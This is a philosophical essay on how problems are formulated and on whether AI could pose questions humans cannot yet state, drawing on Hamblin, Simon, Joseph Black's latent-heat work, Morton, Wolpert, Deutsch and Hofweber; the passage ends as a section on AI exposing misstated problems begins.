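# Using AI to formulate problems humans cannot yet state correctly

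## What it takes to state a problem

Problem formulation is the step before solving, in which someone notices a difficulty, puts it into words and decides what would count as resolving it. People often get this step wrong because they ask about something that does not exist, leave the goal vague or lack a concept that the right question needs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve many of the problems people give them, including open research problems in mathematics. It is much less clear whether they can help formulate problems by finding the fault in a question, proposing a better one or supplying a distinction that nobody has drawn. It is also unclear how anyone would check such help, since a person who does not understand a question is badly placed to judge it or its answer. This difficulty is close to Meno's paradox, Plato's puzzle about how anyone can look for what they do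 not yet know.

### Questions as divisions of possibilities

The usual account of what a question is starts with the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Hamblin (1958), in *Questions*, tried to describe questions as logical objects in their own right, where others had reduced them to statements of some sort. He laid down three postulates:

1. An answer is a statement, even when the speaker utters only a word or two.
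2. The possible answers exclude one another, and together they exhaust the possibilities.
3. To know what a question means is to know what would count as an answer to it.

In their handbook chapter *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1994) show what follows from the postulates. A question divides the set $W$ of all the ways the world could be into cells $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ that do not overlap and together cover $W$. Each cell is a candidate answer, and answering the question means naming the cell that contains the actual world. Someone can understand a question without knowing which cell that is, just as someone can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true.

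The question "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain or in Germany?", heard as a choice among three countries, has three candidate answers, but all three are false if Jones lives in Peru. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel wrote in 1976, in a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry repeats, that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the truth of that statement is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. This question presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three countries. The reply "he lives in none of them" denies that presupposition, and Belnap and Steel call it a corrective answer. In the partition picture, the presupposition fails in one region of $W$, separate from the rest.

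This picture does not fit some questions. "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" may have a dozen good answers, none of which rules out the others. "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" has no obvious complete answer when Ann stays at home. Logicians have since built looser theories. In inquisitive semantics, for example, any information that resolves the issue is an answer, and answers can overlap. These changes matter to linguists, but a question still needs possibilities that somebody can tell apart, which is the most important point for stating problems.

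### Four grades of failure

Attempts to state a problem can fail in at least four ways, which run roughly from the easiest to cure to the hardest.

1. A misstated problem is one in familiar concepts whose wording is wrong, ambiguous or dependent on a false assumption. The question about Jones is misstated if he lives in Peru. Everyone involved already has the words for a better version.
2. An ill-structured problem is one whose goal, allowed moves or test of success nobody has fixed. "Design me a house" is the standard example. There is no list of candidate answers yet, and no rule for recognising a correct one.
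3. A missing-concept question is one that nobody can ask until someone draws a distinction that nobody yet draws. The possibilities it would separate look like a single possibility.
4. An ungraspable question, if there are any, is one that no human could understand even with help. Philosophers who believe in such questions speak of cognitive closure, the state of a mind that cannot form the concepts some truth requires.

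These are grades and not kinds. A problem can sit between two of them, or move from one to another as people learn more.

### Ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, popularized the term "ill-structured". *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the starting point, the goal and every state in between can be represented in what Simon called a problem space. Third, the problem space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and those a solver might merely consider. Fourth, it can represent anything the solver may learn along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation matches the laws of nature exactly. Sixth, all of this takes only a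 practical amount of computation and search.

An architect's commission has almost none of these marks. The client supplies a number of rooms and a budget, which Simon's architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. No test exists for a good house. Nobody could list in advance every structure and material that might come up, and Simon's own list includes ice and camel hides. It is also hard to predict from the plans how a building will turn out. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

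Simon described how architects design a house even though the commission as a whole is never well structured. They break "house" down into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. On reaching the heating, the architect recalls or looks up requirements that nobody mentioned at the start, such as holding the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below outside. That subproblem is well structured, or close to it. Simon pictured a problem solver alternating with a retrieval process. The solver works on whatever problem is in front of it, and the retrieval process keeps changing that problem by recalling new constraints, subgoals and options.

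Simon then argued that seemingly well-structured problems share the features of ill-structured ones. For example, a solver looking for a proof in formal logic may search hopelessly in the original notation but finish quickly by borrowing an analogy or a truth table. Simon thought ingenuity generally involves going beyond the original problem space in this way. He therefore found no real boundary between the two kinds of problem. Problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a particular solver.

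Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems a structure, but he did not accept that preparing the problem is the real work and solving it is clerical. He and Allen Newell had pointed out that if solving were clerical, only the first in a run of similar tasks would give anyone trouble.

Researchers disagree about what this means for machines. Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need a new kind of mechanism for ill-structured problems. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed the claim after four more decades of research and supported it, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, use Simon's distinction for nearly the opposite purpose. They connect ill-structured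 problems with problem finding, which means choosing and framing a problem rather than solving a given one, and argue that language models are good at solving but often fall short at finding. Their evidence is thin, since it consists of reports from experienced researchers, and they leave open whether the gap will last. Simon's paper also fits their argument poorly, because he wrote it to deny that ill-structured problems are out of reach for machines.

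Simon conceded that a solver fits new information to the formats it already has. This helps the solver understand the information, but it also means that existing formulations tend to survive. That seems more worrying for the optimist than anything in the essay on astronomy. The architect's method works because the architect can find the missing requirement in memory, in a handbook or by asking a specialist, but sometimes nobody knows what the missing requirement is.

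### Heat and temperature

Pour 1 kg of water at 80 °C onto 1 kg of ice at 0 °C in a well-insulated vessel. What temperature does the mixture reach? Someone who treats heat and temperature as the same thing will reason that the warm kilogram loses as many degrees as the cold one gains, so that they meet halfway:

$$\frac{80 + 0}{2} = 40\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The mixture in fact ends near 0 °C, with all the ice gone. The modern arithmetic is short. Water gives up about 4.18 kJ per kilogram for each degree it cools, so cooling 1 kg from 80 °C to 0 °C releases

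$$4.18 \times 80 \approx 334\ \text{kJ}$$

and melting 1 kg of ice takes about 334 kJ. The melting uses up practically everything the warm water had to give, and what remains could not warm the mixture by more than a small fraction of a degree.

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black did this experiment in the eighteenth century. His *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, which John Robison published from Black's manuscripts in 1803, describes putting a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F (80 °C). The mixture was no hotter than water about to freeze.

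In 1757, when Black began lecturing at Glasgow, "Where did the heat go?" was not the obvious question it seems now. As far as he knew, everyone believed that a solid at its melting point needs only a very small addition of heat to turn liquid, and that it takes in no more heat than the thermometer registers afterwards. If $\Delta T$ is the rise on the thermometer and $\Delta Q$ is the heat that has entered the body, then on this view $\Delta Q$ is just $\Delta T$ scaled by the amount of stuff, so if $\Delta T$ is zero then $\Delta Q$ is zero too. Ice that melts without warming might take in hardly any heat, or it might take in a great deal. Anyone who measures heat by the thermometer alone cannot represent the second possibility, so they cannot ask which of the two is the case, because their view allows only one answer.

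Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which let him ask how much heat ice absorbs as it melts without its temperature rising. He found that melting ice takes as much heat as an equal weight of water gives up in cooling from 176 °F to 32 °F, a difference of 144 degrees. The modern value on that scale is 143.

Black got there using an observation available to everyone in a cold country, that snow takes weeks to melt. He remarked that if the common opinion had been right, a snowfield at its melting point would have turned to water within minutes and caused appalling floods. Earlier, Daniel Fahrenheit had mixed mercury with water at the request of the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave. In the figures Black uses to illustrate the result, water at 100 degrees and an equal volume of mercury at 150 settle at 120 instead of the expected 125, so the mercury loses 30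 degrees while the water gains only 20. Black concluded that equal volumes of the two liquids need different quantities of heat to warm by one degree. Boerhaave had published the experiment but did not see the question it raised. He concluded that heat spreads out evenly by volume, which the experiment contradicts.

The same episode shows that the grades have no sharp boundaries. The old problem about melting was a missing-concept question before Black, but for anyone who has read him it is only a misstated one, which a physics teacher can correct in an afternoon. People before Black did talk about quantities of heat. In hindsight, their mistake can be written down as a false presupposition, like the one in the question about Jones: they assumed that the heat a body gains equals what the thermometer shows. But someone needs Black's distinction to write that presupposition down. The line between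 missing-concept and ungraspable questions is no sharper, because it depends on how much help one allows and how long one is prepared to wait.

Black's own question was also flawed. He wrote of a "matter of heat" concealed in the water, as though heat were a substance that must have gone somewhere. Physicists later gave up that idea. In 1847 James Joule suggested that latent heat goes into separating the particles of a body against their attraction. By the strict Belnap and Steel test, a question about where a substance went has no true answer if there was no substance. Black still got very nearly the right figure by pursuing his question, which suggests that a question can be worth asking even when it rests on a false presupposition and nobody can yet state it properly.

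### Asking power and answering power

If new distinctions bring new questions, a better mind might end up with more problems than a worse one. The philosopher Adam Morton discussed this in The Philosophers' Magazine as Lockhart's problem, named after Michael Lockhart, who had suggested it to him in conversation. The problem is whether greater thinking power would leave us less puzzled by the world, because we could answer more questions, or more puzzled, because we could ask more of them.

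In his earlier book *Bounded Thinking*, Morton argued that nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether a little more intellect would solve most of the problems just beyond our grasp, or would reveal complications that we do not see now and have no hope of dealing with. The answer depends on how complicated the world is compared with what brains can do.

In the magazine article, Morton restates the problem so that it applies to any creature, with or without language. Answering power is the ability to get out of difficulties, and a creature has more of it than another if it can escape many that the other cannot. Asking power is the ability to tell possibilities apart, and a creature has more of it if it can distinguish some that the other cannot. Morton connects this ability to asking because he thinks all puzzlement involves something like "why this rather than that?", and nobody can wonder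 about this without being able to tell this from that. In his example, a vet feeds a week-old orphan puppy cow's milk from a bottle. Nearly everything about the situation is wrong for a puppy, but the puppy is content because it cannot tell a bottle from a teat. At six months, the same dog will hunt persistently for a ball that is not where it landed, since it can now distinguish "ball there" from "ball not there" and so can be puzzled.

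Humans may be in the puppy's position about some things. Morton imagines that physicists explain dark matter by some new process, and that the explanation passes its tests and becomes widely accepted. In this scenario the explanation is false, but it differs from the truth in ways no human could detect, so nobody suspects that anything is wrong.

He conjectures that the two powers tend to rise together, because one way to solve more problems is to distinguish more possibilities. He cites the progress of physics, which separated force, momentum and kinetic energy, and later heat from temperature. More capable creatures would then have more problems as well as more solutions, and might be about as puzzled as we are, over matters we don't notice.

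Morton presents this as a guess, and his reason supports only a tendency. Drawing new distinctions is one way to solve more problems, but searching faster, remembering more and checking more cases can also greatly increase answering power without adding concepts. Asking power, as he defines it, also covers only what a creature can react to differently. Boerhaave could certainly tell 120 degrees from 125. Telling possibilities apart is necessary for asking a question, but someone must also see that the difference needs explaining.

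### Three levels of AI involvement

AI systems are an obvious place to look for the two powers coming apart, since a system might solve a great deal without ever posing anything. To find out, one needs a record of who formulated what. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, offer a scale for this. They work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, where AI systems have lately contributed to a run of results. They sort cases by the origin of the decisive formulation, however old or hard the problem may be:

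- Human-formulated (F-0): people give the system a theorem, conjecture, construction or counterexample problem that is specific enough for its task to be finding a solution.
- AI-refined (F-1): a person supplies a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem, reduction, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- AI-originated (F-2): with only broad guidance about the field, the system identifies a research question and gives a substantive account of why it is new and why it matters, before anyone selects it for further work.

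Under the last condition, a formulation does not count as AI-originated if the AI only restated a person's problem, produced a near variant of it, or supplied a motivation after the fact. A claim to F-2 therefore needs good evidence of how the exchange began and continued, which a finished paper rarely contains.

Black's case can illustrate the scale. Suppose a system knew only the physics of 1750. If someone asked it for the final temperature of the ice and water, the problem would be human-formulated. If someone asked why predictions about mixtures keep failing, and the system proposed tracking quantity of heat separately from temperature, the problem would be AI-refined. If someone told the system only to look into heat, and it asked how much heat ice absorbs without warming and argued why the answer would matter, the problem would be AI-originated.

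Tian and Narayanan applied the scale to 24 recent results obtained with AI assistance and classified all of them as human-formulated. Some of the results are impressive, including several separate proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a one-bit summary of a message can reveal about a noisy copy of it. AI systems sometimes sharpened intermediate questions, but no public account established that a system had originated a research problem.

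Taken at face value, these cases show considerable ability to answer questions and no sign of a matching ability to pose them, but there are reasons for caution. Tian and Narayanan say that their cases are illustrative and based on public descriptions that are often brief, and that an author might be unwilling to disclose that the question came from a machine. The sample also leans heavily towards conjectures that already had names. A researcher who brings a famous conjecture to a model isn't asking it to pose one of its own, so the 24 classifications may reflect how people use these systems as much as what the systems can do.

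## Whether some questions lie beyond human grasp

The last of the four grades of failure, a question that no human could understand, is the only one that might not exist. People misstate problems every day, and Joseph Black's work on heat illustrates a missing concept, but nobody can give an example of a question beyond all human understanding. If there are no such questions, people could in principle come to understand any question a machine produces, given enough time and good teaching. Otherwise, they may one day have to take a machine's question on trust or ignore it.

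The lack of examples of ungraspable questions is only weak evidence against them, because anyone who could state one would have grasped it. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber makes a similar point in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018) about "ineffable" facts, which humans can neither think nor say. General arguments can still make it reasonable to believe in such facts, even though nobody can give an example. Hofweber distinguishes them from facts that are merely hard to know or state. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but anyone can think that it was odd. Nobody could live long enough to state the distance between every pair of those grains, but that fact is only a long list of simple ones. Hofweber reserves the term "completely ineffable" for facts that humans could not think or state even with unlimited time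 and memory.

He also describes a test. Suppose an alien knows some fact and has mastered a human language. If it still cannot convey the fact to us, the fact is beyond us in the relevant sense. The test also applies to questions. On Hamblin's account, understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer, so a question would also be beyond our grasp if all its possible answers failed the test.

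### Minds with built-in limits

Most arguments for a limit to human understanding begin with creatures that understand less than we do. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose mental age stays at nine. They could never grasp many truths that other adults can, and there might be beings who exceed us as far as we exceed them. Nagel thought it seemed "crazily self-important", at least at first sight, to suppose that the universe contains only what we can think about.

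Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this only explains why it is natural to believe in a limit. Nagel's opponents know they are departing from the natural view and think they have good reasons, which Nagel does not answer. Edward offers a different case. A child who can play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show this on the board, but the child cannot follow, and their tests suggest that the child never will. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation. Similarly, a superior being might give an explanation that no human could understand, even though it used only human concepts.

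Hofweber would probably group the chess case with the grains of sand, since the child might need only a better memory. But this kind of limit could be as much trouble as a missing concept for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's question.

Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor attributed the limits of human understanding to the structure of the mind. Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they never could. Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its structure prevents it from grasping some truths, and he thought human minds are bounded. In 1989, Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A dog, for example, is cognitively closed to the properties of electrons.

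McGinn also named problems he thought humans cannot grasp, including free will, the self and how the brain produces consciousness. He believed these problems have ordinary scientific answers. But he suspected that humans understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness cannot be understood this way because conscious states are not combinations of brain parts.

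Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn's evidence only concerns how baffling these problems feel. People are representationally closed to something if they cannot produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. McGinn needs to show representational closure, but he argues only for psychological closure. Quantum mechanics suggests that people can be psychologically closed to a theory and still be able to produce it. Perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive that a particle can be in two places at once, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately. If the theory is broadly right, they have represented particles correctly without grasping the theory intuitively.

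What people find intuitive also changes. Vlerick and Boudry cite the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that the motion of the earth and the existence of deadly microbes once seemed just as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. They also mention Daniel Dennett's view that well-designed thought experiments can expand what people find intuitive. Moreover, people seldom think unaided. Notation, instruments and metaphors let them handle things they could never hold in mind at once, so the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to what people can do with tools and colleagues.

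Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have only blocked McGinn's argument, not shown that humans can grasp every question. Their distinction also doesn't clearly cover someone who could write down a machine's question, manipulate it correctly and check candidate answers without any sense of what it is about. Whether that person has grasped the question is partly a matter of definition.

A further problem with McGinn's examples is that people can ask about them. Philosophers have asked for centuries how matter gives rise to mind, and on McGinn's view they just can't reach the answer. Failing to grasp a question and failing to answer it are not wholly separate, since a person who could not recognise any candidate answer would only half understand the question. But his examples are at best evidence of answers beyond us, rather than of questions we cannot ask.

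### What evolution suggests

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute asks whether some ideas are as basic to understanding reality as the idea of a question, and as far beyond us as that idea is beyond a paramecium. He gives several reasons to think that human science and mathematics capture only part of what there is.

One of Wolpert's arguments that some questions lie beyond human grasp is based on how much energy intelligence requires. Weight for weight, the brain uses far more energy than almost any organ except the heart and liver. Natural selection should therefore have given humans roughly the least intelligence needed for foraging on the African savanna. Wolpert then assumes that a complete science requires some mental abilities that neither helped humans survive there nor arose as side effects of abilities that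 did. He concludes that humans lack those abilities, because natural selection would not have favored them.

The conclusion follows, but the assumption already contains much of what Wolpert needs to show. If a complete science requires only the abilities that toolmaking, hunting and talk already required, the energy brains use gives no reason to expect a gap in what we can understand. The argument also has to account for achievements such as particle physics, which never helped our ancestors survive. Wolpert himself wonders why we are capable of it. He suggests that culture and technology extended human minds, which then produced more culture and technology. He suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities we started with and added no new kinds. He may be right, but he offers no way to tell an enlarged ability from a new one.

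He also argues from statistics. Every other species that has ever lived, he says, lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality, because human science has features that no member of that species could understand. Humans are the one species he cannot score. He applies a crude version of Laplace's law of succession, which covers cases where a property has some unknown frequency $p$ and every value of $p$ was equally likely at the start. If all of the first $n$ cases had the property, the probability that the next one has it is

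$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With a billion species, this comes to about 0.999999999, so humans are almost certainly deficient as well.

Wolpert's argument has a problem because it judges other animals by whether they can understand all of human science. They cannot, but if we apply Laplace's rule to that inability, it predicts with the same near-certainty that humans cannot understand human science, which is false. The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, but humans supplied the standard for judging the other animals. Wolpert would need a measure of deficiency that does not come from human science, and nobody has one. The animals do show that a creature can be incapable of understanding something and never notice. The same could be true of humans, but the animal cases don't establish how probable it is.

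Wolpert's extrapolation from evolutionary history seems more reasonable. Mass extinctions aside, the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over time, so future organisms will probably have some that no creature has now. But a new ability need not bring ideas that humans can't understand. People don't navigate by sonar as bats do, but they understand sonar well enough to build it, even if they don't know what it is like to be a bat.

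### What logic shows

Wolpert's next argument comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system with a few basic features, including enough arithmetic, cannot prove some truths. For such a system $T$ there is a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$T$ does not prove $G$". If $T$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true. A mathematician can add $G$ to the axioms, but the stronger system $T'$ has an unprovable sentence of its own, and the same happens however many times the step is repeated.

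Computers form a similar ladder. No ordinary program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Computer scientists imagine a machine with an oracle, a device that answers this question at once. But that machine could not answer the same question about machines with that oracle. That would take a stronger oracle. Wolpert infers that however we augment our minds, there could be minds further up the ladder that we cannot match.

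Those minds would know more answers, but the ladder gives us no reason to think they would have questions that we lack. $G$ is a sentence in the language of $T$, so anyone who can read that language can ask whether it is true. Anyone who can read a program can ask whether it stops. We can describe every finite rung of the oracle ladder in the language of ordinary arithmetic. In Adam Morton's terms, climbing the ladder increases answering power but not asking power. Wolpert concedes this later in the essay. He sets aside the limits that Gödel, Alfred Tarski and others discovered because he can describe them, and he is concerned with what nobody could describe.

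He may have let Tarski go too quickly. In the 1930s Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Give every sentence $S$ a code number $\ulcorner S\urcorner$, and suppose that some formula $\mathrm{True}(x)$ held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. A construction like Gödel's then produces a sentence $L$ for which

$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner L\urcorner)$$

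So $L$ is true if and only if it is not true, and there can be no such formula. Someone who speaks only this language can ask about any particular sentence, such as whether 7 is prime, but cannot ask which code numbers belong to true sentences, because they have no way to express that property. This gap in what they can ask is much closer to what Wolpert wants.

Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetical truth cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic itself. Mathematicians define it in a richer language, usually that of set theory. Truth for the richer language's own sentences cannot be defined in that language either, but it can be defined in a still richer one. The theorem therefore does not put any question beyond humans, because it does not identify anything that would be undefinable in every language people could learn.

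### Thinking in finite strings

Wolpert thinks others have neglected an argument about the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Wolpert finds it suspicious that ordinary speech and writing have the same form. An ant that could describe the universe only in terms of pheromone trails might think itself lucky to have exactly the right tools for the task. Perhaps people do mathematics in strings because they talk in strings, and perhaps strings can capture only a small part of reality. He wonders what mathematics would be like if a proof were a continuous curve, or had several dimensions, or were random in some essential way.

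Part of this worry has an exact version. Someone could list all the finite strings, beginning with those of length one and going on to length two, so there are only countably many of them. Georg Cantor showed that nobody could list all the sets of whole numbers. Given any list $S_1, S_2, S_3, \dots$, the set

$$D=\{\,n : n\notin S_n\,\}$$

is missing from it, because $D$ disagrees with each $S_n$ about the number $n$. Every set of numbers corresponds to a property, and every property to a question about which numbers have it. Any one language can therefore name only countably many of these properties and must leave out nearly all of them. Hofweber makes the same kind of count with facts about real numbers. He considers whether words such as "this", which pick out different things on different occasions, could make up the shortfall, and thinks that they would not help much.

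This proves that there are more questions than strings to ask them in, provided that properties exist whether or not anyone can pick them out. It is less clear what people lose by being unable to ask the rest. If no description in any learnable language picks out a set, then asking about its members means asking about an endless list of numbers with no statable pattern. Hofweber's own distinctions also weaken the argument. He is not interested in facts that escape us only because we can't refer to some object, since an alien who could refer to it could give us a name for it. Real numbers and sets of numbers are objects, so the argument may only show that we miss facts of this kind.

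The same limit applies to everything that works with finite strings, including every AI system that runs on a digital computer. If strings constrain humans as severely as Wolpert believes, they also constrain language models, because these models learn from human text and produce more of it.

Wolpert's broader worry is that there may be mathematics no string could define. Logicians have studied infinitely long sentences, but he notes that they define and reason about them in ordinary finite text, so they only refer to something they cannot grasp directly. He also admits that his own essay is a finite string and might therefore miss whatever would refute it. He thinks this is no reason to reject the essay, just as mathematicians still trust their theorems although they cannot prove their systems consistent from within. That defence seems fair, but mathematicians have a long record of theorems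 that held up, and there is no comparable record for claims about what lies beyond all strings.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argued the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He compares human thought to computing. Early calculating machines each did one sort of job, but any computer above a fairly low level of complexity can run any program, and such computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that human thought crossed a similar threshold.

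Deutsch then asks those who believe in ideas beyond human grasp to say what we lack. If aliens merely think faster or remember more, we can make up the difference with time, writing and computers. If no amount of speed or memory would help, he considers the claim no better than an appeal to the supernatural, since it assumes that part of the world cannot be explained. He also doubts that this part could be isolated from the rest, because what happened there might undermine our explanations of the part we thought we understood.

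If he is right, Wolpert's comparison with the ant fails. A system that becomes universal gains an enormous range at once, without needing selection for each part of it, so talk around a campfire could lead to physics with less luck than Wolpert supposes.

The weak step in Deutsch's argument is the one from computing to explaining. The universality of computers concerns what a machine can work out by following rules. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of a chess program's calculation and still not see why the move is good. Deutsch could reply that this person has not yet looked for the explanation, but then the universality of human explanation is a separate conjecture, which the facts about computers suggest but do not prove. His charge of supernaturalism also seems hasty. A fact could have a natural explanation that some other creature understands and we cannot,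 which is what McGinn believed about consciousness.

Deutsch's challenge is still useful, because bees and nine-year-olds lack so many things that comparisons with them don't show which lack would be crucial. Hofweber has the best candidate. He considers whether we might be missing objects, properties or structure, and thinks structure is the real worry. For example, no list of objects and their properties can express the "because" in "the bridge fell because the bolt broke". A mind without any such connection could not acquire it by learning new names. We may lack other forms of thought in the same way, though nobody can describe one.

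### Recognising a mind one cannot translate

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of such a mind makes sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he denied that any truth could be stated in another language but not in ours. He argued that believing in concepts wholly beyond ours means believing in a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate. Tarski had shown how to define truth in a language by giving a condition for each sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence, and Davidson concluded that we have no idea of truth in a language apart from translation. He added that we could have no evidence of an untranslatable language either, because we recognise noises as speech only by working out what the speaker believes and means.

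Nagel's nine-year-olds are a difficulty for this argument, because they could reason the same way about their own language and wrongly conclude that no truths lie beyond them. Edward adds that even if Davidson's claim is correct, it would not show that humans can understand everything, since the child at the chessboard has words for the whole explanation and still does not understand it.

Morton, in The Philosophers' Magazine, answers the point about evidence with a chain of people. A five-year-old knows that an adult understands things she does not. The adult knows the same about a genius, and the genius knows that another person, whom the adult would take to be insane, is making sense. It is easier to understand that one person ascribes a thought to another than to understand the thought itself. So the child can learn, through the adult and the genius, that the apparently insane person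 is thinking, although she could not begin to say what.

Davidson's essay had already considered a similar chain. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. When a Saturnian tells us that he is translating Plutonian, Davidson wrote, we should begin to wonder whether we have translated the Saturnian correctly. This is a good reply if the chain is our only evidence, but usually we have more. Someone who cannot follow a mathematician can still see that other mathematicians check the proof and that engineers rely on the result. With such evidence, Morton's chain gives good reason to believe that a thinker is thinking, although it doesn't help us understand the thought.

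### Why a limit might not show

If there are ineffable facts, it is odd that nobody, including scientists, ever seems to find something that no concept fits. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always gives another integer. A creature that knew only the integers and these three operations would never meet a fraction, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two integers. It could state the answer to every question it could ask, such as what 7 times 8 is. It would need division, or a single fraction such as ½, to get beyond the integers.

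Hofweber suggests that there may be facts humans cannot represent. When we can represent an event, we can generally represent its cause, and when we can represent a fact, we can generally represent its explanation. Our concepts would then form a closed system inside a larger reality, and ordinary inquiry would never take us outside it. He thinks such facts would matter mainly for claims about everything there is, such as the claim that everything is material, and he recommends modesty about those claims.

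This picture conflicts with McGinn's. If we can state the explanation of anything we can represent, then we can state the explanation of consciousness, even if we never discover it or it never seems intuitive. The famous unsolved problems would then be the wrong place to look for a limit. But almost nothing could count as direct evidence for this picture, because if it is true, science will look just as it would if nothing were beyond us.

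Hofweber then questions an assumption of his own case, that facts exist independently of us and we can put some of them into words. He thinks there is good but inconclusive reason to reject it. On the alternative view, "everything is effable" just sums up the instances that a speaker's own language provides, such as that snow is white is effable and that grass is green is effable. Each instance is true, so nothing is ineffable. He recognises that this may look like a mere trick. The obvious worry is that a creature confined to the integers could reason in the same way about its own language and overlook the fractions. In a separate essay, Hofweber (2018) argues outright for a form of idealism in which human minds in particular are central to reality, and grants that this should seem somewhat absurd.

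### What a machine could tell us

Wolpert ends with six ways people might still learn something about what they cannot conceive. They might build a computer that exceeds the theoretical limits of ordinary computers, extend their own minds, learn to talk with whales, make contact with extraterrestrials, design cleverer biological descendants, or develop AI. Wolpert expects successors with far greater mental abilities than ours, biological or artificial, within 50 to 100 years, and he proposes that we ask them.

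Wolpert thinks the decisive step will come from many AI systems dealing with one another. His example is the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Suppose two systems are about to enter such a contract and a third can read it in advance. The third can demand money from one of them by threatening to pay that same system later. The threat works because the payment would depend on what that system does under the contract, and the other party to the contract would know this. Smart contracts can contain arbitrary programs, so no general method can predict what a network of them will do. Wolpert recalls the flash crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading programs took 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes.

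As with the halting problem, anyone can ask what a network of trading systems will do next, but the question is hard to answer. By the standard Wolpert used to set Gödel aside, an unpredictable market is not evidence of ideas that humans cannot conceive.

His suggestion that we ask is better. Anyone could understand a yes or no to "Do you understand anything that no human could?", but it would be hard to know whether to believe the answer. Hofweber's alien example suggests that the evidence might be a system that communicates well with people in general but repeatedly fails to convey one idea, even though it uses that idea to get results people can confirm without understanding it. Even then, the system might be teaching the idea badly, and researchers have only begun to test how well people can learn a machine's concepts.

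It may also be wrong to rank such a system above us on a single scale of intelligence. Nagel's superior beings and the minds further up Wolpert's hierarchies do stand above us, and Hofweber places us on a scale between the honeybee and imagined higher creatures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject such a scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so equally plausible weightings could give very different scores. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make.

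Chilson and Schwitzgebel's discussion of image classifiers shows how abilities could differ without one being higher than the other. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the reading of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that such systems respond consistently to real features of the data that humans do not see. In Morton's sense, such a classifier has asking power that we lack, since it reacts differently to two things that look the same to us, but nobody would call it a superior mind. Humans can still grasp the difference, since anyone can compare the two files and find the altered pixels.

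Even without a single scale, a system that did better than humans at every task would rank above us however one weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is much less likely than a continuing mixture of strengths and weaknesses, as long as machines are built so differently from brains. Their argument weakens the inference from "better than us at many things" to "full of ideas we could never understand", because a system's lead in one area no longer indicates how far it is from us in others.

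*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "alien" as applied to AI, one of which concerns how likely humans are to discover something. Being unlikely to be discovered is a much weaker condition than being beyond human grasp. Few people before Black were likely to ask how much heat ice absorbs while its temperature stays the same, but a student can now understand the question in minutes. A machine could be useful just by reaching such questions sooner than people would.

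## How AI exposes faults in problems people have already stated

People can misstate a problem even when they have all the concepts they need to state it correctly. AI systems have exposed many such errors, mostly by accident. This happens when a model's answer differs from the official one, and an expert who investigates finds that the model was right or that the question had no single right answer.

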